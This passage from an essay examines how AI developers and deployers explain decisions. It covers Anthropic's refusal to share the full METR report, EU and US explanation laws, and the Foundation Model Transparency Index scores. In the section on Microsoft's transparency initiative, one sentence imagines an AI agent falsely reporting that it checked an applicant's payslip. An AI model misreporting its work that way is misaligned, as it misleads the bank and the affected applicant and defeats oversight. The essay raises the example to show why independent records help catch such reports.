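Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. On 4 December 2026, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the withheld information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that a reason not to publish information did not justify keeping it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

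Byrne's distinction seems logically right to me, but a committee with many members and staff may be more likely to leak than six evaluators working on Anthropic's premises, though White's letter doesn't make that argument. Byrne also sees the refusal as a sign that AI companies put competition before public safety. Competition and safety are hard to separate here, because Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down. Disclosing information that speeds up its competitors would cost Anthropic money and, by its own account, make the world less safe.

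### A test for withholding

A company that wants to withhold part of an explanation could ask itself four things:

1. What harm would the information do, to whom, and how?
2. Which part of it would cause that harm? The company should release the rest.
3. Which independent person can see the withheld part and say whether the reason holds?
4. Has the company recorded its reason, and a date on which it will look at the question again?

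Suppose the bank worries that competitors will copy its scorecard. The harm would come from disclosing the exact weights, so the bank can still tell an applicant the main reasons it refused her, the figures it used about her, and how to get a review. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or the bank's regulator, could check a sample of refusal letters against the weights, so the bank wouldn't need to host a team of evaluators. The bank's record might read: "We do not publish the weights, because a competitor could use them to copy the model. Our auditor has seen them and confirmed that our refusal letters are accurate. We will review this decision in January 2028."

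COMPAS would have failed the test in Loomis's case. Its developer had named a harm, but it withheld the weights from the defense as well as from competitors, and Loomis had no independent expert who could examine them for him. Anthropic did better with the METR report. It named the harm, let METR see the evidence, and allowed METR to describe what was missing. But it removed so much that outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether it withheld only what would cause the harm.

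The bank should write its record when it introduces the scorecard. If it waits until an applicant complains, it will already know which details would help her case, and she will have good grounds to doubt its reason for withholding them.

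## Where has the law turned the promise into a duty?

Some laws require companies to explain AI-assisted decisions, mainly ones that affect a person's money, job or home. Unlike most company principles, these laws specify who must receive the explanation and what it must contain. The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a new law in Colorado.

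| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A company that makes a fully automated decision with serious effects | The person it is about, if she asks | How the company used her data to reach the result | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Deployers | How to use the system and interpret its output, its accuracy and its known risks | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
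| AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and deployers | People who deal with AI or see content made with it | That AI is involved | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Authorities, firms that build on the model and, for a summary of the training data, the public | Technical documents, capabilities and limits | Applies since 2 August 2025 to new models |
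| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The affected person, if she asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable until 2 December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | People refused credit | The specific main reasons | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers | Deployers | Uses, limits, kinds of training data, and what deployers need for their own explanations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
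| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers | People with an adverse outcome | The system's role, and how to correct data and get a review | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The refused phone customer in the earlier examples resembles a woman in a real case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile operator refused the woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her a bad risk.

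CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. Besides her score, it had told CK little except that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already explained enough.

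When CK sued again, the Vienna court noticed that the agency's information seemed to be false. The information showed her credit standing as very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required the agency to tell her.

The GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, because nobody can contest a decision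 without understanding the reasons for it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to hand over its formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer. The Court of Justice replied that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that the agency could tell CK how much different facts about her would have changed the result.

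This is a counterfactual explanation. A company can give one even for a complicated model, and the judges said complexity is no excuse for failing to explain. But they said only that the Vienna court "could" accept such an answer. A misleading counterfactual, like the advice that the loan applicant needed an income of 75,000, might not be enough.

If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it can't simply refuse. It has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. CK may still never see the formula, but unlike Loomis, she can have someone independent check it.

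This right applies only if the applicant asks for an explanation and the decision was fully automated. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal, but a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes this harder. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling counts a credit score itself as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it. An applicant whose loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence may still have no claim under this provision.

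The right can also be slow to enforce. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling. The rule could change too, since the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the amendments still had to go through the legislative process.

### What the AI Act requires so far

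Article 86 of the AI Act could help the applicant whose loan officer made the final decision. It lets an affected person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when a human made the decision, as long as the decision relied on the system's output and significantly affected the person. The system's use must also be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

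It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for listed high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the applicant's lawyer could argue that it has applied since August. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the delayed sections include the article that defines a high-risk system. I think the bank has the better practical argument, but no court appears to have settled the point.

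Article 13, which is among the delayed rules, requires the developer of a high-risk system to make its output interpretable to deployers and to supply instructions. These must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, information that helps explain its output. This would help banks that must explain a model somebody else built. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the EU delayed the high-risk rules so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities would be ready first. Until the rules apply, a bank that needs this information has to require it in the contract with its supplier.

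Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Under it, chatbots must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, and companies that publish deepfakes must label them. Developers must also mark AI-made content so that software can detect it. The grace period for this last duty ended on 2 December 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

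A company that promises European customers only to label its chatbots is therefore promising little more than to obey the law. But Article 50 would not have helped CK, because the agency's system scored her without her ever dealing with it. The GDPR does more for someone in her position, since it requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions even if they don't ask.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They must keep technical documents for the authorities, publish a summary of their training data, and tell firms that build on a model what it can and can't do. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on another company's model, the bank is entitled to the information for firms, but its customers get only the public summary, from which they can't learn why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

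### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must give the customer specific reasons in writing, or tell the customer how to get them. Regulation B sets out the details. It is quoted at length in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer credit.

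Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons when it denies credit, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. Saying that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low isn't enough. The lender must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she won't see the connection to her credit.

But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American bank could write only "debt ratio too high; recent missed payment". The applicant would learn what to work on, but not how much lower her debts had to be. The Act also doesn't require the bank to tell her that it used AI.

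The official commentary on Regulation B also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare an applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just qualified. On the bank's scorecard, her debts were the main reason under the first comparison, and her missed payment was the main reason under the second. Since a lender may not leave out any principal reason, the bank would be wise to give both.

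In its 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these rules to complicated models. It concluded that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. A lender could not simply copy the top result from SHAP or LIME into a letter, and copying a language model's written reasons would be even riskier.

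The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including one on lenders' use of its sample refusal forms. In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. The National Consumer Law Center observes, in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), that in the notice, the CFPB does not question any of the documents' conclusions.

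The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B. A lender still has to give accurate reasons, and it probably can't do so if it can't explain its model's decisions. The CFPB is less likely to pursue a lender that doesn't give accurate reasons, but other federal agencies and the states share some of its powers, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves.

### Colorado's second attempt

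Colorado's law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services, as well as credit. The state passed its first AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. After xAI challenged that law, a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to the National Law Review. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the earlier duties on algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on disclosure. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

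The law applies if a system "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't avoid it just by having a human make the final decision. It partly settles which applications need explaining by listing exceptions. Spam filters, advertising and product recommendations are exempt, so the film service would owe its viewers nothing under this law. Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. That would probably include the tool that ranks scans, even though its mistakes could do far more harm than a bad film suggestion.

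Before such a system influences a decision, the company must give notice that it uses one. If the outcome is bad for the person affected, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person how to correct mistakes, how to ask for a human review, and how to find out who built the system and which kinds and sources of data it used. The system's developer must give the company the information it needs to do this.

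The law still gives companies some discretion. The right to a human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may be almost as flexible as "appropriate". A company can also withhold trade secrets. It must tell the person that it has done so, but unlike EU law, this law does not require a regulator or court to see the material and decide whether the company can withhold it.

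The statute also requires a company to describe the system's role, but doesn't expressly require it to give the reasons for the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would close this gap by requiring companies to give the principal reasons specifically. If a score was among those reasons, the company would have to tell the person her score and the data behind it. If the company had inferred something about her, such as her social class from her address and past jobs, it would have to say so. A company unable to explain the principal reasons accurately would be breaking the law.

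That last provision closely resembles the CFPB's withdrawn circular, and it may be dropped from the final rules. The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the final rules, which will determine whether a rejected job applicant gets specific reasons or only learns that a computer score counted for half of the decision.

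Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A person who received no explanation can't sue under this law. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

### When a voluntary promise becomes binding

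A company can also create a legal risk by publishing a promise that no law required. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement, including one in a company's published principles, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices.

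The FTC has applied the ban on deceptive business practices to claims about AI. In a December 2024 complaint, it alleged that the facial recognition company IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, although it claimed to have used millions of faces. IntelliVision settled and accepted an order barring such misrepresentations, so no court ruled on the allegations. The case concerned claims about the software's performance and training, not a broken promise to explain its decisions.

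The same reasoning could cover a promise to explain. Suppose a software firm's website says of its hiring tool, "Every rejected candidate receives the main reasons." Employers buy the tool partly because they want to treat candidates fairly, but the tool never sends any reasons. The FTC could act without an AI law, because the firm made a false statement about its product that affected its customers' choices.

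The FTC would have a much weaker case if the website said, "We strive to provide appropriate explanations," because it would have to show what customers took this to mean and that the firm had not tried. An unqualified statement like Philips's, that it is transparent about which functions use AI, carries more legal risk, which may be one reason companies prefer vague promises.

The applicant can't enforce the FTC Act, because only the government can. The FTC has no authority over banks under the Act, though bank regulators can apply the same ban to them. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise before breaking it, as Google was free to do with its promise of "relevant explanations". But an American bank must tell a refused borrower why, even if it deletes every mention of explanation from its AI principles.

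## How much do companies actually disclose?

AI developers publish a good deal about what customers may do with their models and much less about how they built them. Researchers have counted these disclosures in detail, but know far less about whether the banks, employers and phone companies that use AI explain their decisions to the people affected.

Developers put most of what they disclose into a few standard kinds of document. The best known is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It lists a model's intended uses, describes the data used to train and test it, and reports test results separately for different groups of people. Suppose a loan model is wrong about 2% of 900 salaried applicants and 20% of 100 self-employed ones. Its overall error rate is only 3.8%, so a bank that saw only this figure might use the model for everyone. A bank that saw the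 separate results would have reason not to use it for self-employed applicants.

IBM researchers proposed a similar document, the FactSheet, at about the same time. They based it on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the purpose, performance, safety, security and origins of a whole service, which may contain several models. If a bank uses one model to read payslips and another to score applicants, a card for each would not show how often the combined system makes mistakes.

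Microsoft writes its Transparency Notes for firms that build on its AI services. They cover what a service can do, where it fails, and how the firm's choices affect it. For example, a bank that uses software to match customers' faces with their passport photos has to decide how close a match to require. A stricter setting keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers.

A system card covers a model together with its safeguards, and often reports tests for dangerous abilities. Developers decide what goes into it, so the contents can shrink from one model to the next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company caught people who broke its rules and when it warned, suspended or banned them, while the card for o3, a later model, had much less about enforcement.

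Microsoft also reports every year on its AI work as a whole. In the first report, Microsoft said its aims were to hold itself accountable and earn "the public's trust". According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the third covers revised internal standards, new tools for testing and monitoring, and work with outside groups. A customer can learn from such a report how Microsoft supervises its teams, but probably not how well those teams tested the product she uses.

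None of these documents could tell a refused applicant why the bank refused her.

### What developers leave blank

Developers don't always complete the standard form for describing an AI model, called a model card. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers most often completed the section on training and least often completed those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A bank choosing a model would need the last two most. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. The link was moderate, but it suggests that a good card can attract users.

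Many of those cards came from hobbyists and small teams, who might have lacked time. Large companies don't have that excuse, but Wan and colleagues found that these companies' cards and technical reports also generally lack essential facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their main models, such as size and architecture.

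### Scoring developers on 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough attempt to measure what large developers disclose. Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the index since 2023. They check each company's main model against 100 indicators and give one point for each adequate disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use.

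In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. Since 2024 they have asked companies to report on each indicator, which lets companies disclose information they hadn't published before. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote the reports for six others. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, settled the rest by discussion, and let the companies respond before finalizing the scores.

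| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average, including companies not listed here | 37 | 58 | 41 |

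One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the paper's average of 40.69 matches only the scores in the table. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that Meta scored highest and Amazon lowest of ten companies in 2023. By 2025 Amazon had overtaken Meta. The highest score in 2024 was 85, from a developer that the 2025 edition does not cover.

Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for its size, languages, subjects and accessibility, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% for information about how people use their models and 26% for computing power and its environmental effects. Developers disclosed least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. By contrast, companies earned 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use and 75% for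 safeguards and guidance for firms that build on their models.

Companies also tended to disclose results without the means to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. Only four companies tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release.

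Some companies now at least say when they are withholding information. Anthropic wrote that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some omissions, such as the risk that competitors could work out its methods from figures on computing power.

### Why did the average fall?

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Several large developers disclosed less, but most of the 17-point fall in the average score has other causes. The clearest is that the researchers scored a different set of companies. The scores of the nine companies in both editions show how much of the fall came from this change.

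| Companies | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 in the 2024 edition | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that appear in both | 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in the 2025 edition | 2025 | 41 |

The companies that left the index had scored above average, which accounts for about three points of the fall. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which accounts for about eight more. The remaining six points come from lower scores among the nine companies that stayed.

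Even those six points are hard to interpret. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five. The other seven companies wrote their own reports in both years and lost less than two points on average. Among those seven, large gains at IBM and Writer slightly outweighed large losses at Meta and OpenAI, but the other three also lost points.

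The indicators changed as well. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in broad terms like "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became more lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. To find out how much the new indicators lowered scores, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures by the 2024 rules.

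The best evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing information they used to give. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft supplied its computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the same information about its newer model. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4.

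Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

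The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The next one should show whether the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data has changed what companies disclose, since the researchers aligned their indicators with the official template.

### What a high score can't tell a customer

A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and those that didn't averaged 25. Some of this gap probably reflects real secrecy. On six indicators that depend only on things anyone can see, such as whether the model is free to download, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But just responding to the first set of scores also raised a company's total by almost ten points on average.

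IBM followed the researchers' instructions especially closely, and almost all of its answers copy the format of their sample answers. The answers are still informative. For example, IBM disclosed that developing its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and Writer was the only other company to give such a figure. But IBM's model is small, so its exact cost may be less useful to a competitor than that of OpenAI's or Google's largest model.

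The points are a crude measure. A company earns as many points for disclosing how much water training used as for disclosing the results of risk tests, though a hospital choosing a model would care much more about the tests.

Even a perfect score would not show that customers had found or understood what a company disclosed. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers searched for information both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found more on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on eight. Most end-users have never heard of system cards, which is unsurprising if specialists overlook this much.

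The index also covers only developers, not the firms that use their models. A bank could build a loan system on a model from IBM, which scored 95 points, and give refused applicants no reasons. Earlier editions came a little closer to covering individual explanations, since they had indicators on how developers justified action against users who broke the rules and whether those users could appeal. The 2025 edition replaced these indicators with others, including one on how often developers take such action.

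### Ordinary firms are harder to check

Much less evidence exists about companies that mainly use AI in their own services. De Laat's 2021 study in *Philosophy & Technology* covered 24 firms that all build their own AI, and he had to rely on what he could find on the web. He credited a few of the largest firms with software tools that help engineers examine a model, but a customer benefits only if someone uses the tools and tells her the result.

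Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it gives employers considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered. But an applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

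Some firms may want to explain a decision but be unable to. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for privacy professionals, Piernot observes that the organization with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. A lender may have bought the score it used from one company, which built it with a model from another. If none of them kept a record of what passed between the systems, the lender can't reconstruct the decision.

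Nobody seems to have scored banks or insurers the way the index scores developers. A consumer organization could do this without access to their models by collecting refusal letters from 200 applicants at each bank, counting how many letters give a specific reason, and asking the applicants what they think the reason means. The results would be better evidence than model cards of whether a company keeps its promise to explain.

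### Reporting to the OECD

Two voluntary schemes might produce better information. The first is an OECD reporting framework that grew out of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Companies answer questions on topics including how they assess risks, secure their systems, govern their AI work and label AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies that deploy AI can take part too, so a bank could report how it supervises its loan model.

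The framework's questions are mainly about a company's practices. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, begins with a question about how the company defines and classifies risks. Microsoft can answer that truthfully and in detail without disclosing how often any of its products has harmed someone. Companies choose whether to report and how much detail to give, and no one scores their answers. This may explain why Microsoft submitted a report under the framework in April 2025 but declined to take part in the Stanford index, though it might also have lacked time for both.

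The reports are still more useful than separate company brochures because the companies answer the same questions. A reader can compare two companies' answers and notice that one gave a number where the other described its values.

### Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative

The second scheme, Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative, is much newer and addresses the missing records. Microsoft (2026) launched it on 17 November 2026, saying that organizations often can't reconstruct what happened between a request to an AI system and the result. Microsoft says it is working with more than 40 organizations, including Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars.

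The initiative has three principles, according to AiSeek's *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026), a summary of the announcement:

- "See" means that an organization should have a record of what it told an AI agent to do, what it allowed the agent to do, which model and data the agent used, and what it did.
- "Verify" means that the record should show whether each piece of evidence came from the model, from the software running it, or from an independent system, so that someone can compare them.
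- "Control" means that the organization should govern access to its data and keep its evidence when it changes models or suppliers.

The second principle is the most valuable, because a bank could use its file system's log to catch an agent that wrongly reported that it had checked an applicant's payslip.

So far these are plans. Microsoft intends to help develop open standards, partly through a NIST project on standards for agents, and to build them into its own products. AiSeek's summary mentions no finished standard or measured results, and it doesn't show how much each of the 40 organizations has agreed to do. Joining is voluntary, and the announcement doesn't require members to show their records to outsiders. The bank would be better able to explain a refusal, but the applicant would still get the explanation only if the bank chose to give it or the law required it. Microsoft and Adobe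 both declined to report to the Stanford index in 2025, so joining a transparency initiative is weak evidence that a company will be open about its own models.

### Are the principles only for show?

Critics have long suspected that companies publish AI principles mainly to protect their reputations. In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that principles alone can't guarantee that AI developers behave well. Medicine also has broad ethical principles, he pointed out, but doctors share the aim of serving the patient, have a long professional history, know tested ways of putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers mostly lack these. He also noted the concern that voluntary principles might delay regulation. Luke Munn went further in 2022 and called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

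Defenders reply that people can hold a company to a published promise. An employee can quote it to her manager, a customer can ask for it in a contract, and a regulator can treat a false statement as deception, as the FTC did with IntelliVision's claims about its software.

Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise. When the Stanford researchers asked about theft in the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies they scored disclosed their security measures, some for the first time. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index, which suggests that the promise became more useful once someone outside the companies asked about it.

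IBM's record also supports the defenders. In 2017 it promised to make clear its main sources of data and its training methods, and in 2025 it earned every point in the index for disclosing what went into its model. The index covered only one IBM model, and IBM had commercial reasons to be open, since it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. The disclosures are still real, though, and a company that wants a reputation for openness has to disclose something if its customers check.

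Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about twice as high on disclosure as those that also sell to consumers, perhaps because most consumers can't check companies' claims. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, and it can switch suppliers if its questions go unanswered. People who use a chatbot rarely ask what data the developer used, and a loan applicant turned down by a model had no say in choosing it.

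De Laat found that about ten of his 24 companies had publicly called for government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses. These ten may have preferred mild rules to strict ones, but the suspicion that companies publish principles to avoid regulation fits only some of the 24.

Voluntary promises did not stop Google from dropping explanations from its principles, or stop most of the companies the researchers contacted from ignoring or declining their questions. Signing a public commitment is also a poor guide to how much a company discloses. Mistral fully signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and scored 18, while AI21 Labs did not sign and scored 66.

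Mittelstadt therefore seems right that principles are not enough. Munn's "toothless" fairly describes a promise like "appropriate explanations" from a bank whose refusal letters nobody collects, but it is too strong for a specific promise that an outsider checks.
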